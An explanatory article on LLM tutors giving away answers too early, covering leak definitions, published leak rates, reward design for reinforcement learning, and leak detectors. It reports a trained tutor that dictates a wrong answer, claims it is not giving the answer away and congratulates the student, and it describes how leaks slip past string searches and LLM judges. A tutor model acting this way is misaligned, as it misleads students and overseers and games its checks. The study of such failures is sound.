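# Early answer disclosure by language-model tutors and the rewards that penalise it

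## What does it mean for a tutor to give the answer away too early?

A language-model tutor is a chatbot, built on a large language model (LLM), that takes a student through a problem by conversation. Early answer disclosure happens when the tutor gives the answer, or a step the student was meant to work out, before the student has worked it out. Researchers mostly call this solution leakage, or a leak for short, though some write "telling" or "handover". Developers can forbid leaks in the tutor's instructions or check each message before it goes out. They can also train the tutor by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many responses, each response receives a numerical score called the reward, and the model is adjusted to make higher-scoring responses more likely. A reward that penalises leaks needs a definition of a leak that a machine can apply, and the researchers who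 have written such definitions disagree about what counts as one.

Two conversations in *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) illustrate the issue with a very easy problem. The student has to find the third term of a sequence that starts 2, 6, where each term is three times the one before. One tutor was an ordinary language model, and the other was a model that the researchers had trained to teach. Another language model played the student both times. The ordinary tutor began by saying that you start with 2 and that tripling gives 6, then asked what to do to the 6. The student said to multiply by three, which gives eighteen. The trained tutor asked what the second term was and what the problem said to do to get from one term to the next. The student answered that the second term was six and that tripling meant multiplying by three. When the tutor asked how to find the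 third term, the student multiplied six by three and got eighteen.

In both conversations the student reached eighteen without the tutor saying the number. But in the telling version the student only repeated an operation the tutor had just carried out on the previous pair of terms. In the guiding version the student had to find the rule in the wording of the problem, turn it into a multiplication and apply it. The difference matters little here, since the rule is printed in the problem, and plenty of teachers would find the ordinary tutor harmless.

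Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) give a cruder case in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*. Someone meant to square a number on a calculator but pressed the square-root key and got 9, and the student had to find the correct answer. The tutor, a general-purpose model called DeepSeek-V3, reasoned aloud that the original number was 81, squared it and gave the answer, 6561. The student only repeated 6561 and said that it thought it understood now.

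### What, when, and with whose permission

Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, defines a leak as the unauthorised disclosure of the answer or the decisive calculation, or as guidance that narrows the search so far that the student no longer builds the key step. Other researchers describe the role of timing more fully. On these accounts together, a leak depends on what the tutor discloses, whether the student has already made an attempt, and whether the tutor had permission to disclose it at that point.

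The final answer is the easiest disclosure to define, though equivalent forms need some care. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether tutors treat students of different backgrounds alike, counts "20 + 4" as a leak for 2 × 12, just as it counts 24. It also counts intermediate results on the way to the solution and the name of the law or concept that the student needed. Macina and colleagues reject a dialogue in which the tutor lays out the whole path and leaves only arithmetic. They treat the question "What do you get when you factor out x?" as if the tutor had stated the decisive step, because it names that step. It is harder to decide when a hint narrows the student's thinking too much. Zhao and colleagues tell their automatic grader to flag hints "specific enough that only one next thought is possible", but every useful hint rules out some thoughts, and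 the phrase gives no way to decide how many should remain.

The same reply can be a leak or good teaching, depending on when the tutor gives it. Suppose a student working on x² − 5x = 0 asks "how do I do this?" and the tutor replies, "What do you get when you factor out x?" Macina and colleagues count this as a leak because the reply names the method before the student has made an attempt, and a bare request for help is not an attempt. A proposed method, one written step, a guess or an account of a dead end would each be enough. Now suppose the student first divides both sides by x and gets x = 5, losing the other solution, x = 0. Macina and colleagues would accept the same question from the tutor here. It directs the student to a method that keeps both solutions, and the student now has a result to compare with it.

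Zhao and colleagues probably would not allow the tutor to suggest factoring. Their rubric lets a tutor safely repeat what the student has already stated, but this student has only tried something else and failed, without ever mentioning factoring. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues are looser than either group. They tell their grader to reject a tutor who gives the full answer upfront or reveals all the key steps in one message, but to allow one who corrects mistakes and explains more when the student does not follow. The groups' percentages of leaking dialogues therefore can't be compared without checking the rule behind each.

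Permission is the element that most definitions leave implicit. Kadir has the tutoring platform settle it before the tutor speaks, by picking one of five "disclosure contracts" for the turn. A message leaks if it goes beyond the contract in force. For x² − 5x = 0, sentences like these would stay within the five:

| Contract | What the tutor may do | A sentence that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit | Ask for the student's next step, giving no numbers and no procedure | "What would you try first?" |
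| Scaffold | Point to a subgoal or a distinction, holding back the decisive calculation | "Could you rewrite the left side so that the solutions are easier to see?" |
| Concept | State a concept without applying it to the numbers in the problem | "If a product is zero, at least one of its factors is zero." |
| Procedure | Name a procedure and leave the student to carry it out | "Factor out x." |
| Worked answer | Give the full solution, with authorisation for this problem | "x(x − 5) = 0, so x is 0 or 5." |

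"Factor out x" counts as a leak under the top three contracts, but the procedure contract calls for it. The tutor may give the worked answer only with authorisation from an instructor's record, an accessibility plan or the platform's own policy, and that authorisation covers only the current problem. A student's claim to have permission is not enough. Kadir tested this on 100 requests, and the software granted all 60 legitimate ones and refused the other 40, of which 20 made false claims of privilege and 20 relied on records whose scope did not match. This tests record-keeping more than teaching, but it shows that a program can decide whether the tutor may disclose something separately from whether a message discloses it.

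Most researchers who train tutors by reinforcement learning have no such record and write one fixed policy into the tutor's instructions. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues forbid the tutor ever to reveal the answer. Macina and colleagues let the tutor demonstrate the key idea on a different example if the student has genuinely tried and produced nothing. Zhao and colleagues would count that demonstration as a leak if the example had the same structure as the problem.

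### How much help is right

Educational psychologists were studying how much help to give students decades before chatbots. They use the term "scaffolding" for help that lets a student take the next step without taking it for them. VanLehn et al. (2007) describe a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton of young children learning to assemble a puzzle. The children gained most from tutors who adjusted their prompts to give just enough information for the child to move forward. Three tutors relied almost entirely on demonstrating the whole assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, an approach that Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". VanLehn et al. also cite a study of college students learning about the heart with a tutor, where students who participated more in the dialogue scored higher on the test afterwards. Correlations like these are suggestive at best, since students who are already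 following well will find it easier to participate.

Older tutoring software had a prewritten series of hints for each step. A student who asked for help got a general hint first, then a more specific one with each further request, and finally a "bottom-out" hint that stated the answer. Some students clicked straight through to the answer, a habit that researchers called gaming the system. Kadir analysed 942,816 logged events from one such system, ASSISTments, and found that about a third were hints of some kind and roughly 6 per cent were bottom-out hints. A language model has no such sequence unless somebody builds one around it. A single process determines both how much to reveal and how to word it, and a friendly, supportive reply can finish the student's reasoning without anyone having decided that it should.

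Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on the older kind of tutor, named the underlying problem the "assistance dilemma" in 2007. A student who gets too little help flounders, but a student who gets too much learns little because the tutor has done the work. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a short reference page, places this trade-off at the centre of the long quarrel between advocates of direct instruction and advocates of discovery, and rejects the idea that either side will be proved right. The best amount of help depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows relative to that goal. A student who has never met factoring may well need to see it done, while one who has dropped a minus sign does not. If that is correct, a tutor that perfectly follows a rule of "never tell" could still be a bad tutor, because the rule takes one side of the dilemma without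 resolving it.

The case for leaning towards holding back draws heavily on a framework called ICAP. Chi and Wylie (2014), in *The ICAP Framework*, sort what students visibly do into four modes:

- *Passive*: the student receives the material and does nothing else with it, as in listening to a lecture without taking notes.
- *Active*: the student handles the material, for instance by underlining a text or copying out the steps of a solution.
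- *Constructive*: the student produces something that goes beyond the material, such as an explanation in their own words.
- *Interactive*: the student does this in dialogue, for example by defending a position or by asking and answering a partner's questions.

Chi and Wylie predict that learning increases as students move from passive to active, constructive and then interactive engagement. The line between active and constructive matters for leaked answers because a student who copies a solution step is only being active, as is one who "explains" a sentence by repeating it verbatim. By this standard, the student who echoed 6561 was active at most, whereas the one who worked out that tripling meant multiplying by three had at least begun to be constructive. Chi and Wylie call visible behaviour a proxy and accept that a student who sits and listens may be thinking hard. Their framework does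 not rule out learning from a disclosed answer. Only experiments with students can show how much learning they lose in practice when a language-model tutor tells them too much.

### The parts of a training run

To train a tutor by reinforcement learning, researchers treat the language model as a *policy* that produces the next message from the problem and the conversation so far. When a student is confused, the model might explain the method 70% of the time and ask a question the other 30%, and training changes these probabilities.

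Training a tutor on thousands of real pupils would be slow and expensive, and unfair to the pupils early in training, so a second language model plays the student. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as this *simulated student*, in conversations of at most 16 messages. Macina and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues chose the same model but instructed it differently. Macina and colleagues gave it no personality and no script of errors, so that it would make its own mistakes. Zhao and colleagues told it to be struggling and unmotivated, and to ask often for the answer outright. In all this work the simulated student is frozen, meaning that training never alters it and it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so it cannot learn as a child does. When researchers report that it has improved, they mean that it answers better with some record of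 the conversation than without. They measure this by the *solve rate*, the share of several sampled attempts that reach the right answer, before or after the dialogue. On the problems that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used, the simulated student's solve rate without a tutor was about 25 per cent.

The tutor receives the *reward* once, at the end of the dialogue. A question in its second message may not help the student until its sixth, and scoring each message on its own would favour whatever looks most helpful right away. The drawback is that a single number covers the whole conversation and doesn't show which message was responsible for it.

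Part of that number is easy to compute, because a program can compare the student's final answer with the answer key. There is no such key for leaks, so researchers use an *LLM judge*, another language model that reads the finished transcript under written instructions and returns a verdict. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues gave their judge one set of instructions about leaking and another about the tutor's manner, ran each twice, and accepted a dialogue only if every verdict was favourable. Macina and colleagues took a majority of three votes and required the judge to quote the offending message whenever it found a leak. The accuracy of these verdicts limits the tutor's training, because the reward does not penalise a leak that the judge misses.

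To turn rewards into changes in the policy, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models to solve mathematics problems. An older and widely used method needs a separate model, typically about as large as the one being trained, to estimate how well a response should score. GRPO instead has the tutor hold several complete conversations about the same problem, eight in this case, and uses their average reward as the baseline. Training makes the tutor's words more likely in above-average conversations and less likely in below-average ones, by an amount that depends on the distance from the average. The student's words are excluded from the update. Because a response's value depends only on how it compares with others in its group, GRPO often uses far more samples per problem than other methods, as the textbook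 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Macina and colleagues use sixteen conversations per problem and a variant of GRPO that is more stable over long dialogues. If one conversation in eight avoids giving the answer away and earns more for it, training makes the tutor more likely to respond as it did there. But if all eight leak the answer and score the same, the comparison does nothing to discourage the tutor from giving it away.

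## How often do language-model tutors give answers away, and why?

How often a training run produces eight conversations in a row that leak the answer depends on how often the model gives answers away initially. Published rates for models not specially trained as tutors range from 5% to 98%. This spread comes from differences in the models, in what the researchers counted, and in what they told the models to do.

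### Rates from 2023 to 2026

In an early test, ChatGPT tutoring on school word problems revealed the solution 66% of the time, even though its prompt described the tutor as a soft-spoken, empathetic person "who dislikes giving out direct answers". The test is from *MathDial*, for which Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2023) paid 91 people with teaching experience to tutor a simulated student, and published about 3,000 of the conversations. ChatGPT then wrote tutor replies for such conversations, with the correct solution and the student's wrong one in its prompt. Three experts each rated 50 replies, and ChatGPT also gave incorrect feedback 59% of the time.

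The same researchers also had ChatGPT hold conversations with a simulated student, and counted how often it stated the final answer before the student reached it. It did so in 16% of conversations by the fifth turn and 32% by the tenth. The two results must measure different things, because if two replies in three gave the solution away, only about 4% of conversations would have no leak after three tutor replies. Presumably the experts objected to much more than a bare final answer. They also agreed only modestly when they rated how much room a reply left the student to think (a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The 66% is best treated as a rough figure for single replies from one 2023 model.

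Human teachers did much better on the stricter count. They had stated the answer by the tenth turn in 4% of conversations, and their simulated students had reached it in 82%, compared with 53% for ChatGPT's students. By their own account, the teachers revealed most of the answer in about 14% of conversations, and they told more as a conversation went on and the student stayed stuck. A script that only asked "What is the next step?" never gave the answer away, and its students succeeded in 25% of conversations.

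Many students get their help from an ordinary assistant that nobody has told to teach. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, examined 14,637 replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 203 students on an introductory AI course at an American university. The students used the model for seven programming assignments in 2024 and 2025, and its only standing instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." Lee and colleagues sorted the replies by how much of the work each one did:

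| Level | What the reply does | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Gives no real help with the task | 2.2% |
| Prompting | Asks the student to reason or try, without pointing to a solution | 2.0% |
| Hinting | Points to a relevant concept, function or error | 0.3% |
| Explaining | Explains an approach that the student still has to apply | 40.3% |
| Solving | Gives a complete solution, ready to use | 55.2% |

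Only 43 of 14,637 replies were hints. The share of complete solutions is probably an underestimate, because the language model that classified the replies sometimes labelled complete solutions as explanations. In a sample of 300 replies that people had also labelled, it made this error 57 times and the opposite error 9 times.

The 55% figure is not a leak rate, because the scale records how much a reply gave away but not whether the student had already made an attempt. Students also asked for much of the help they got. Requests to write something drew the most complete help, averaging 3.72 on a scale from 0 to 4, though conceptual questions were close behind at 3.38. Students most often asked for more writing after a complete solution, and asked a conceptual question after an explanation. The replies may not have caused this difference, since a student who wants finished code will tend to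 keep asking for it whatever the model does.

Lee and colleagues also looked at three exams the students took without AI. The average level of help a student had received explained only one or two percentage points of the variation in scores beyond what earlier results and the student's side of the chats explained, and none of these improvements was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the leaks were harmless, because more than 95% of the replies were in the top two levels of help, so hardly any students had a tutor that mostly asked questions and gave hints.

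Two tests measured how often language-model tutors gave answers away over whole conversations with simulated students. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used 500 mathematics problems held out of training, and Google's Gemma3-27B judged whether the tutor had leaked the answer. In 2026, Macina and colleagues used 494 such problems and allowed up to 22 turns, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. In the table below, LearnLM is Google's line of models specialised for teaching, and the others are general-purpose models. The number before "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters.

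| Model | Leak rate, 2025 test | Leak rate, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.6% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41.9% | |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.0% | |
| GPT-4o | 35.2% | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.6% | |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 2.6% | |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 0.9% | |
| Qwen3-14B | | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | | 9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | 5% |

Qwen2.5-7B appears in both columns, with leak rates of 29% and 93%. The two groups used different prompts, judges and rules about partial leaks, and their results for this one model differ by more than most models differ from each other. The difference would matter a great deal in training. If leaks were independent across conversations, a model that leaks 93% of the time would leak in all eight conversations on a problem more than half the time, leaving GRPO no leak-free conversation to reinforce. At a 29% leak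 rate, this would almost never happen.

Some of the 2026 figures may be unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged its own conversations, which might make its leak rate look too low, although it also found few leaks from Qwen3.8-27B, a competitor's model. Macina and colleagues mark Qwen3-14B's results as unreliable because more than 15% of its conversations broke off early. But tutors usually have fewer chances to leak the answer in shorter conversations, so its true rate is probably very high anyway.

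A model with a low rate on this test can still help far too much. Macina and colleagues placed some of the same models at 100 points in real tutoring transcripts, again with a simulated student, and had a judge score how well each model avoided helping too much, from 0 to 1. With a plain prompt, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.71, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.67 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.52. About 15% of Qwen's moves supplied an answer and another 18% explained something. Human tutors are a lenient standard here, since those in the transcripts used about 29% of their moves to give answers or solve the problem together with the student.

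Conversation length also matters. *SafeTutors*, a benchmark covering mathematics, physics and chemistry, found that pedagogical failures rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in longer dialogues. These figures don't measure how often tutors give answers away, because they also count other failures, such as reinforcing a student's misconception. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that tutors get worse as a conversation goes on. A tutor with a constant 17.7% chance of failing in each reply would fail at least once in about 79% of eight-reply conversations. The result for the student is much the same, because a tutor that withholds the answer in seven replies can still give it away in the eighth.

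### Why models answer instead of teaching

The usual explanations concern how developers build language models. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Macina and colleagues argue that this text consists disproportionately of questions followed by answers. A forum post asking how to solve an equation usually has a solution underneath, while transcripts of a teacher waiting for a pupil to try something are much rarer. A model that continues a conversation in the most typical way will therefore give the answer.

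This explanation is plausible, but Macina and colleagues offer it as background and don't test it. A proper test would pretrain otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text, which is very expensive. The nearest evidence comes from the 2023 work, in which Macina and colleagues further trained Flan-T5, a small model with 780 million parameters, on the human teachers' conversations. It stated the final answer in 4% of conversations by the tenth turn, the same as the teachers and far below ChatGPT's 32%, though its students also succeeded less often than ChatGPT's (39% against 53%). That fits the idea that models reproduce the kind of conversation they have learned from. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers give no count for Flan-T5 before the extra training. Pretraining also can't be the only cause, because Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemini models presumably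 learned from much the same sort of text as the others but leaked in under 10% of conversations.

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to produce the kind of reply people favour, using replies that people have written or compared. This process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), often scores one reply at a time, which favours immediate help. For x² − 5x = 0, a rater might see one reply that gives the solutions 0 and 5 and another that asks what the two terms have in common, and has to choose before seeing whether the question helps the student. A model trained on thousands of such choices learns to favour giving the answer over asking a question.

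*TeachLM* (2025), a paper on training models with real learning data, describes annotators instructed to make responses as complete as possible in as few turns as possible. Even a good guiding question fails both criteria. These arguments seem strong, but neither *TeachLM* nor Macina and colleagues (2026) compares one model before and after preference training under the same tutoring prompt. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of a given leak rate is due to preference training.

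Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey of research on LLM tutors, that a model trained to be correct will usually give the student the full answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested a similar case by training Qwen2.5-7B with a reward only for the student's solve rate after the conversation. Its leak rate rose from 29.3% to 89.5%. The starting model, the problems and the judge were the same, so the reward is the natural explanation.

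The result also weakens the idea that tutors give answers away only because their replies are judged one at a time. That tutor's reward covered the whole conversation, so a question that helped the student later could have earned full credit. The tutor still learned to give the answer, because doing so earned as much reward or more. However, the experiment rewarded the *student's* right answers. In ordinary training, a model is rewarded for its own right answers to mathematics problems, with no student present, and the experiment does not settle whether this affects how the model tutors. Recent reasoning models have very likely had a lot of that training, and some of them are among the models in the table that give answers away least.

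Then there is the instruction itself, which is much easier to vary than pretraining. In 2026, Macina and colleagues ran four models through the 100 transcript moments twice, once with the plain prompt and once with a prompt that stated what the judge would be looking for. The scores for avoiding too much help rose for all of them:

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt stating the criteria |
|---|---|---|
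| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.52 | 0.81 |

These models can evidently withhold answers, but by default they often don't. The comparison somewhat favours prompting, since the models are in effect given the marking criteria in advance. *TeachLM* is more sceptical of prompting, arguing that no finite set of rules can capture how a good teacher adapts to different students. It reports running into these limits during the development of an in-house tutor for project work. Evidence from older models supports that view, since instructing ChatGPT to avoid direct answers achieved little in 2023. For the newest models, a careful prompt is at least easy to try before designing a reward.

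### Do larger models leak less?

The cleanest evidence on model size suggests that larger models leak answers more often. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same problems with the same judge, and the 72B model leaked about twice as often as the 7B one. The pattern isn't perfectly regular, because the 3B model leaked slightly more than the 7B. Moving to bigger models may therefore not reduce the need to train against leaks, even though a larger model ought to be better at following an instruction to withhold the answer.

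One possible reason is that a tutor can only give away an answer it can find. The simulated student's solve rate rose by 5 percentage points after a conversation with the 3B model and by 39 points with the 72B model. Better teaching might account for some of the difference, but the student answered with the conversation still in view, so a leaked answer would also raise the solve rate.

Size may not explain why Qwen3.8-27B leaked the answer in 9% of conversations in the 2026 results and Qwen2.5-7B in 93%. The models are generations apart, and the newer one also reasons privately before it replies, so it can work out the solution where the student can't see it. Neither size nor private reasoning is enough to prevent leaks on its own, since Qwen3-14B is twice as large as Qwen2.5-7B, reasons privately, and leaked most of all. Macina and colleagues also tested the 4B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5,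 which leaked in 17% and 23% of conversations. Those figures are of little use for comparing sizes, because 70% of the 4B model's turns reached the student empty, and an empty message can't leak the answer. The two Gemini models differed by about ten conversations out of 494.

Studies of teaching quality more generally don't support the claim either. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (2025) compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 with GPT-4o. The smallest model, Llama3-8B, passed the check on how it responded to a student's error 68% of the time, against 47% for Llama3-70B and 55% for GPT-4o. The margins of error are between 11 and 14 points, so the ranking is uncertain, and the check doesn't measure leaks. Larger models did follow simple instructions far better. When asked for three recommendations, the 8B model complied 35% of the time and the 70B model 94%. Models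 that are better at following a formatting rule apparently aren't also better at teaching. *SafeTutors* likewise found that increasing model size does not reliably help.

Specialised training seems to affect leaking far more than model size does. In the 2025 test, the two LearnLM models leaked answers in under 3% of conversations, compared with 35% for GPT-4o on the same problems. But they raised the student's solve rate by only 1.5 and 4.3 percentage points, compared with 33 for GPT-4o. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that LearnLM 2.0 penalises leaking too heavily and gives too little help to students who need more direct guidance. Their suspicion is reasonable, although the solve rate exaggerates GPT-4o's advantage because leaked answers raise it.

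## How is a leak detected?

Every leak rate depends on a detector, which may be a simple search for the answer, a trained classifier, a language model or a person. A detector can flag a harmless reply (a false alarm) or fail to flag a leak (a miss). Researchers measure both kinds of error by comparing the detector's results with labels that people assign to a sample of replies.

Suppose people read 100 tutor replies and label 20 of them leaks. A detector flags 15 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 harmless replies. Its *sensitivity*, the share of leaks it catches, is 15/20, or 0.75. Its *specificity*, the share of harmless replies it passes, is 72/80, or 0.90. The detector agrees with the people on 87 replies, but a detector that never flagged anything would agree with them on 80. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is about 66% here, given how often the detector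 and the people each label a reply a leak. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which is (0.87 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.62, for this detector and 0 for one that never flags anything.

### Searching for the answer

The simplest detector searches the tutor's message for the answer. It takes almost no compute, and anyone can see why it flagged a message. It works best when the answer is a single number, but even then it misses some leaks and flags some messages that don't give the answer away.

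*Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Jin Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) tests tutors on simulated students that try to talk them into giving the answer. In one problem, a man catches 8 fish, then 12 more than that, then 60% more than his second catch, and the student has to find the total, which is 60. Early in the conversation, the tutor repeats that the third catch was "60% more", which a search for the digits 60 would wrongly flag as a leak. Later, before the student has worked out the third catch, the tutor lists the catches as 8, 20 and 32 and asks the student to add them. The search would miss this message, although the tutor has done the hardest calculation in the problem for the student.

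Answers in words are harder to match. Jangra and Muresan (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, had 18 open models write hints for 1,000 science questions whose answers averaged about one and a half words. They measured leaks with a string match and, to catch subtler disclosures, with a language model. One hint, for a question about the most abundant metal in the earth's crust, was to think of foil and cans. A string match would pass this hint because it doesn't contain the word "aluminium", but most adults could answer the question from it. A string match would also miss an answer given in an equivalent form. Even the language model that marked the learners' answers in this study rejected OH⁻ because the answer key had "hydroxide ions".

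Jangra and Muresan's formal definition of an acceptable hint doesn't settle cases like the foil and cans. For a question q with answer a, a hint h must satisfy P(a | q, h) < 1, where P is the probability that the user then answers correctly. A hint that raises that probability from 10% to 99% therefore passes. Jangra and Muresan also measured how much better a language model answered with the hints than without them. They found a trade-off between this gain and leakage, as one would expect, since a hint that contains the answer is very informative.

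Other types of question need different searches. For multiple-choice questions, Jin Zhao and colleagues searched for the correct letter or the text of the correct option. A loose search would raise false alarms whenever the answer is A, which is also an English word. For programming exercises, they extracted the code from the tutor's reply and ran the official tests on it. This shows very precisely whether the reply contains a working program, but it would also flag a tutor for repeating a program the student had already written, and it misses anything less than a working program. Tutors in these conversations often began with guiding questions, moved on to pseudo-code and fragments, and finally joined the fragments into a full solution. The tests can detect a leak only at that last step, after the tutor has already done most of the student's work.

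### Lists of forbidden terms

A wider search uses a list of everything the student is supposed to produce, including intermediate results and the name of the method. The search needs to exempt words the student used first, or the tutor could never discuss the student's idea. For x² − 5x = 0, the list might contain "factor", "0" and "5". The tutor is then flagged for saying "factor" only if the student has not said it first.

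Flagging the number 5 is a typical false alarm, because it is printed in the equation and the tutor can't read the problem aloud without saying it. A typical miss is the question "What could you take outside a bracket?", which gives the method away without using a listed word. The exemption also causes a miss when a student asks whether to factor or use the quadratic formula, because both terms become exempt and the tutor can choose between them for the student without breaking any rule.

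Kadir's rule-based checker for tutors' messages is the closest thing to such a list with published error rates. It looks for the answer, numbers derived from it, equations and the decisive operations. In its first test, on 200 purpose-written cases, half of them leaks, it had a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 20%, which is worse than chance. After Kadir rewrote the rules to fit those cases, it scored 100% on both. On 200 new cases, in which the leaks were disguised, its specificity was 97% and its sensitivity was zero. In 240 live conversations, it intervened 99 times but stopped none of the 12 leaks that a majority of three LLM judges had found.

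A checker like this can also be far too strict. In another of Kadir's tests it replaced 503 of a tutor's 599 replies with stock messages. Three LLM judges read the original replies, and 392 of them drew an objection from at least one judge. So at least 111 of the replaced replies had drawn no objection.

### Human labels and trained classifiers

People can recognise a leak in any wording, and their labels are the usual standard for testing other detection methods. In one widely used scheme (Maurya et al., 2025), annotators rate a tutor's reply on eight aspects of teaching, including "revealing of the answer". Jiaxu Zhao and colleagues, who adapted the scheme for *EduFair-Bench*, report that Maurya et al. found LLM judges often unreliable on the subtler aspects.

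Human labels also contain errors. Jangra and Muresan asked 41 adults to answer science questions with the help of hints and to judge whether each hint had given away the answer. The participants rated 1,149 hints, but only after seeing the correct answer. A vague hint can look like an obvious giveaway to someone who already knows the answer, which would produce false alarms. Annotators are more likely to miss a leak when they see only a single reply, since a tutor can give away a solution over five messages, none of which looks bad by itself.

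People also have to agree on what counts as a leak. Three researchers labelled 180 tutor turns for Jiaxu Zhao and colleagues, comparing labels and revising the rules over four workshops. Their agreement on leaks reached 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two raters. The three people who rated conversations for Kadir agreed much less, with kappas between 0.24 and 0.63 depending on the pair.

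Human labelling is too slow for training runs that produce thousands of conversations, so one option is to train a smaller model to predict the labels. Such a classifier is fast and consistent, but it learns whatever features accompanied leaks in its training examples. It may flag a tutor for confirming an answer that the student reached alone, because the message looks like one that gives the answer away. It may also miss a leak phrased as a friendly question if most of the questions in its training data were harmless.

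Results from a related kind of model suggest caution. MathTutorBench, a benchmark for tutors, includes a model trained to score how well a single reply teaches. Macina and colleagues used it to compare Qwen3-14B's replies with those of human teachers at the same point in a conversation, and Qwen3-14B's reply scored higher 70% of the time. In their other test, Qwen3-14B leaked the solution in 98% of full conversations. The two tests used different conversations, and the scoring model was not designed to detect leaks. Even so, a tutor can evidently write individual replies that score well and still give away the solution in nearly every conversation.

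### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs only written instructions, not training examples, and it can use earlier messages to interpret a later one. Researchers have to decide whether it assesses each message or the whole conversation.

Jiaxu Zhao and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b label every tutor turn, with the conversation so far as context. They instructed it to choose "leak" in unclear cases. The human annotators followed more lenient rules, which allowed a tutor to hint at a direction or narrow the scope without supplying content. The model's typical false alarm is therefore a pointed hint that a person would accept.

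A judge can miss a leak when it relies on the form of a message rather than its content. In one chemistry conversation, the tutor asked whether the student could recall why a fluid is called supercritical, then gave the reason in the next sentence. The judge credited the tutor with leaving the student something to do, but the human annotators did not. Although this disagreement was about the scaffolding labels, not the leak label, a judge that credits a tutor just for asking a question could easily miss leaks in the same way.

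Judging turn by turn also raises more false alarms if one flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%, of conversations in which the tutor sends eleven harmless messages. A judge that reads the whole conversation at once has only one chance to raise a false alarm, but it can miss one bad message in a long transcript.

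Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues have a judge assess the whole conversation and decide whether the tutor guided the student properly or revealed too much too early. The judge must reject the conversation if the tutor gives a full answer at the outset, puts all the key steps in one message, or walks through the entire solution while the student contributes nothing meaningful. It should accept questions, hints, confirmation of correct reasoning and gradual clarification, along with corrections and fuller explanations when the student doesn't follow. The judge writes a short explanation and then a verdict, "OK" or "REJECT".

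These instructions come with four worked examples, two acceptable and two unacceptable. In one acceptable example, the student wants to integrate x·e²ˣ. The tutor asks which technique suits a product of functions, and the student suggests integration by parts. In one unacceptable example, the student asks for the limit of sin(5x)/x as x approaches 0, and the tutor replies that it is 5.

These instructions don't define "too early" or specify how many key steps a tutor may supply over several messages, which leaves the judge to decide. A tutor may explain a step at length after the student has failed at it three times, but a judge could easily mistake the long explanation for a leak. The instructions also have no slot for the correct answer, so the judge has to work out whether a number in the transcript is the solution.

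A conversation that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print as an example of good guidance shows what a detector could miss. One of their trained tutors is helping a student with the calculator problem whose answer is 6561. The student notes that the number entered must be a perfect square, and the tutor replies that the original number must be 9² and asks what 9² is. The student answers 81. The tutor then says that 81 is the correct final answer, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and asks the student for the answer. The student repeats 81, and the tutor congratulates the student for figuring it out alone.

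A search for the right answer, 6561, would find nothing in this conversation. But the tutor made the one inference the problem required at that point and dictated a wrong answer to the student. A judge that looks for a disclosed *correct* answer might pass the conversation because the dictated answer was wrong, while a judge that treats any dictated answer as a leak would reject it.

### Combining a search with a judge

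Jin Zhao and colleagues use the two methods in sequence. A digit match checks every message for the answer, and an LLM judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then decides whether each match is a real leak. The judge can reject false matches like the sentence about 60% more fish. The system also checks the student's messages, and the conversation stops as soon as either side reveals the answer, which mostly settles who said it first.

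A reply counts as a leak here only if both stages flag it. Requiring both produces fewer false alarms than the digit match alone, and any that remain will come from messages that contain the right digits and that the judge misreads. It can't reduce misses, because the judge only reads messages that the digit match has flagged. In one conversation, GPT-5 told the student that the answer was a whole number in a narrow range, such as between 9 and 11. If both ends are excluded, the answer must be 10, but a search for 10 would not find it. The researchers noticed such cases when they read the transcripts but didn't count them, because the tutor had not explicitly stated the answer, so GPT-5's leak rate of 4.58% excludes them.

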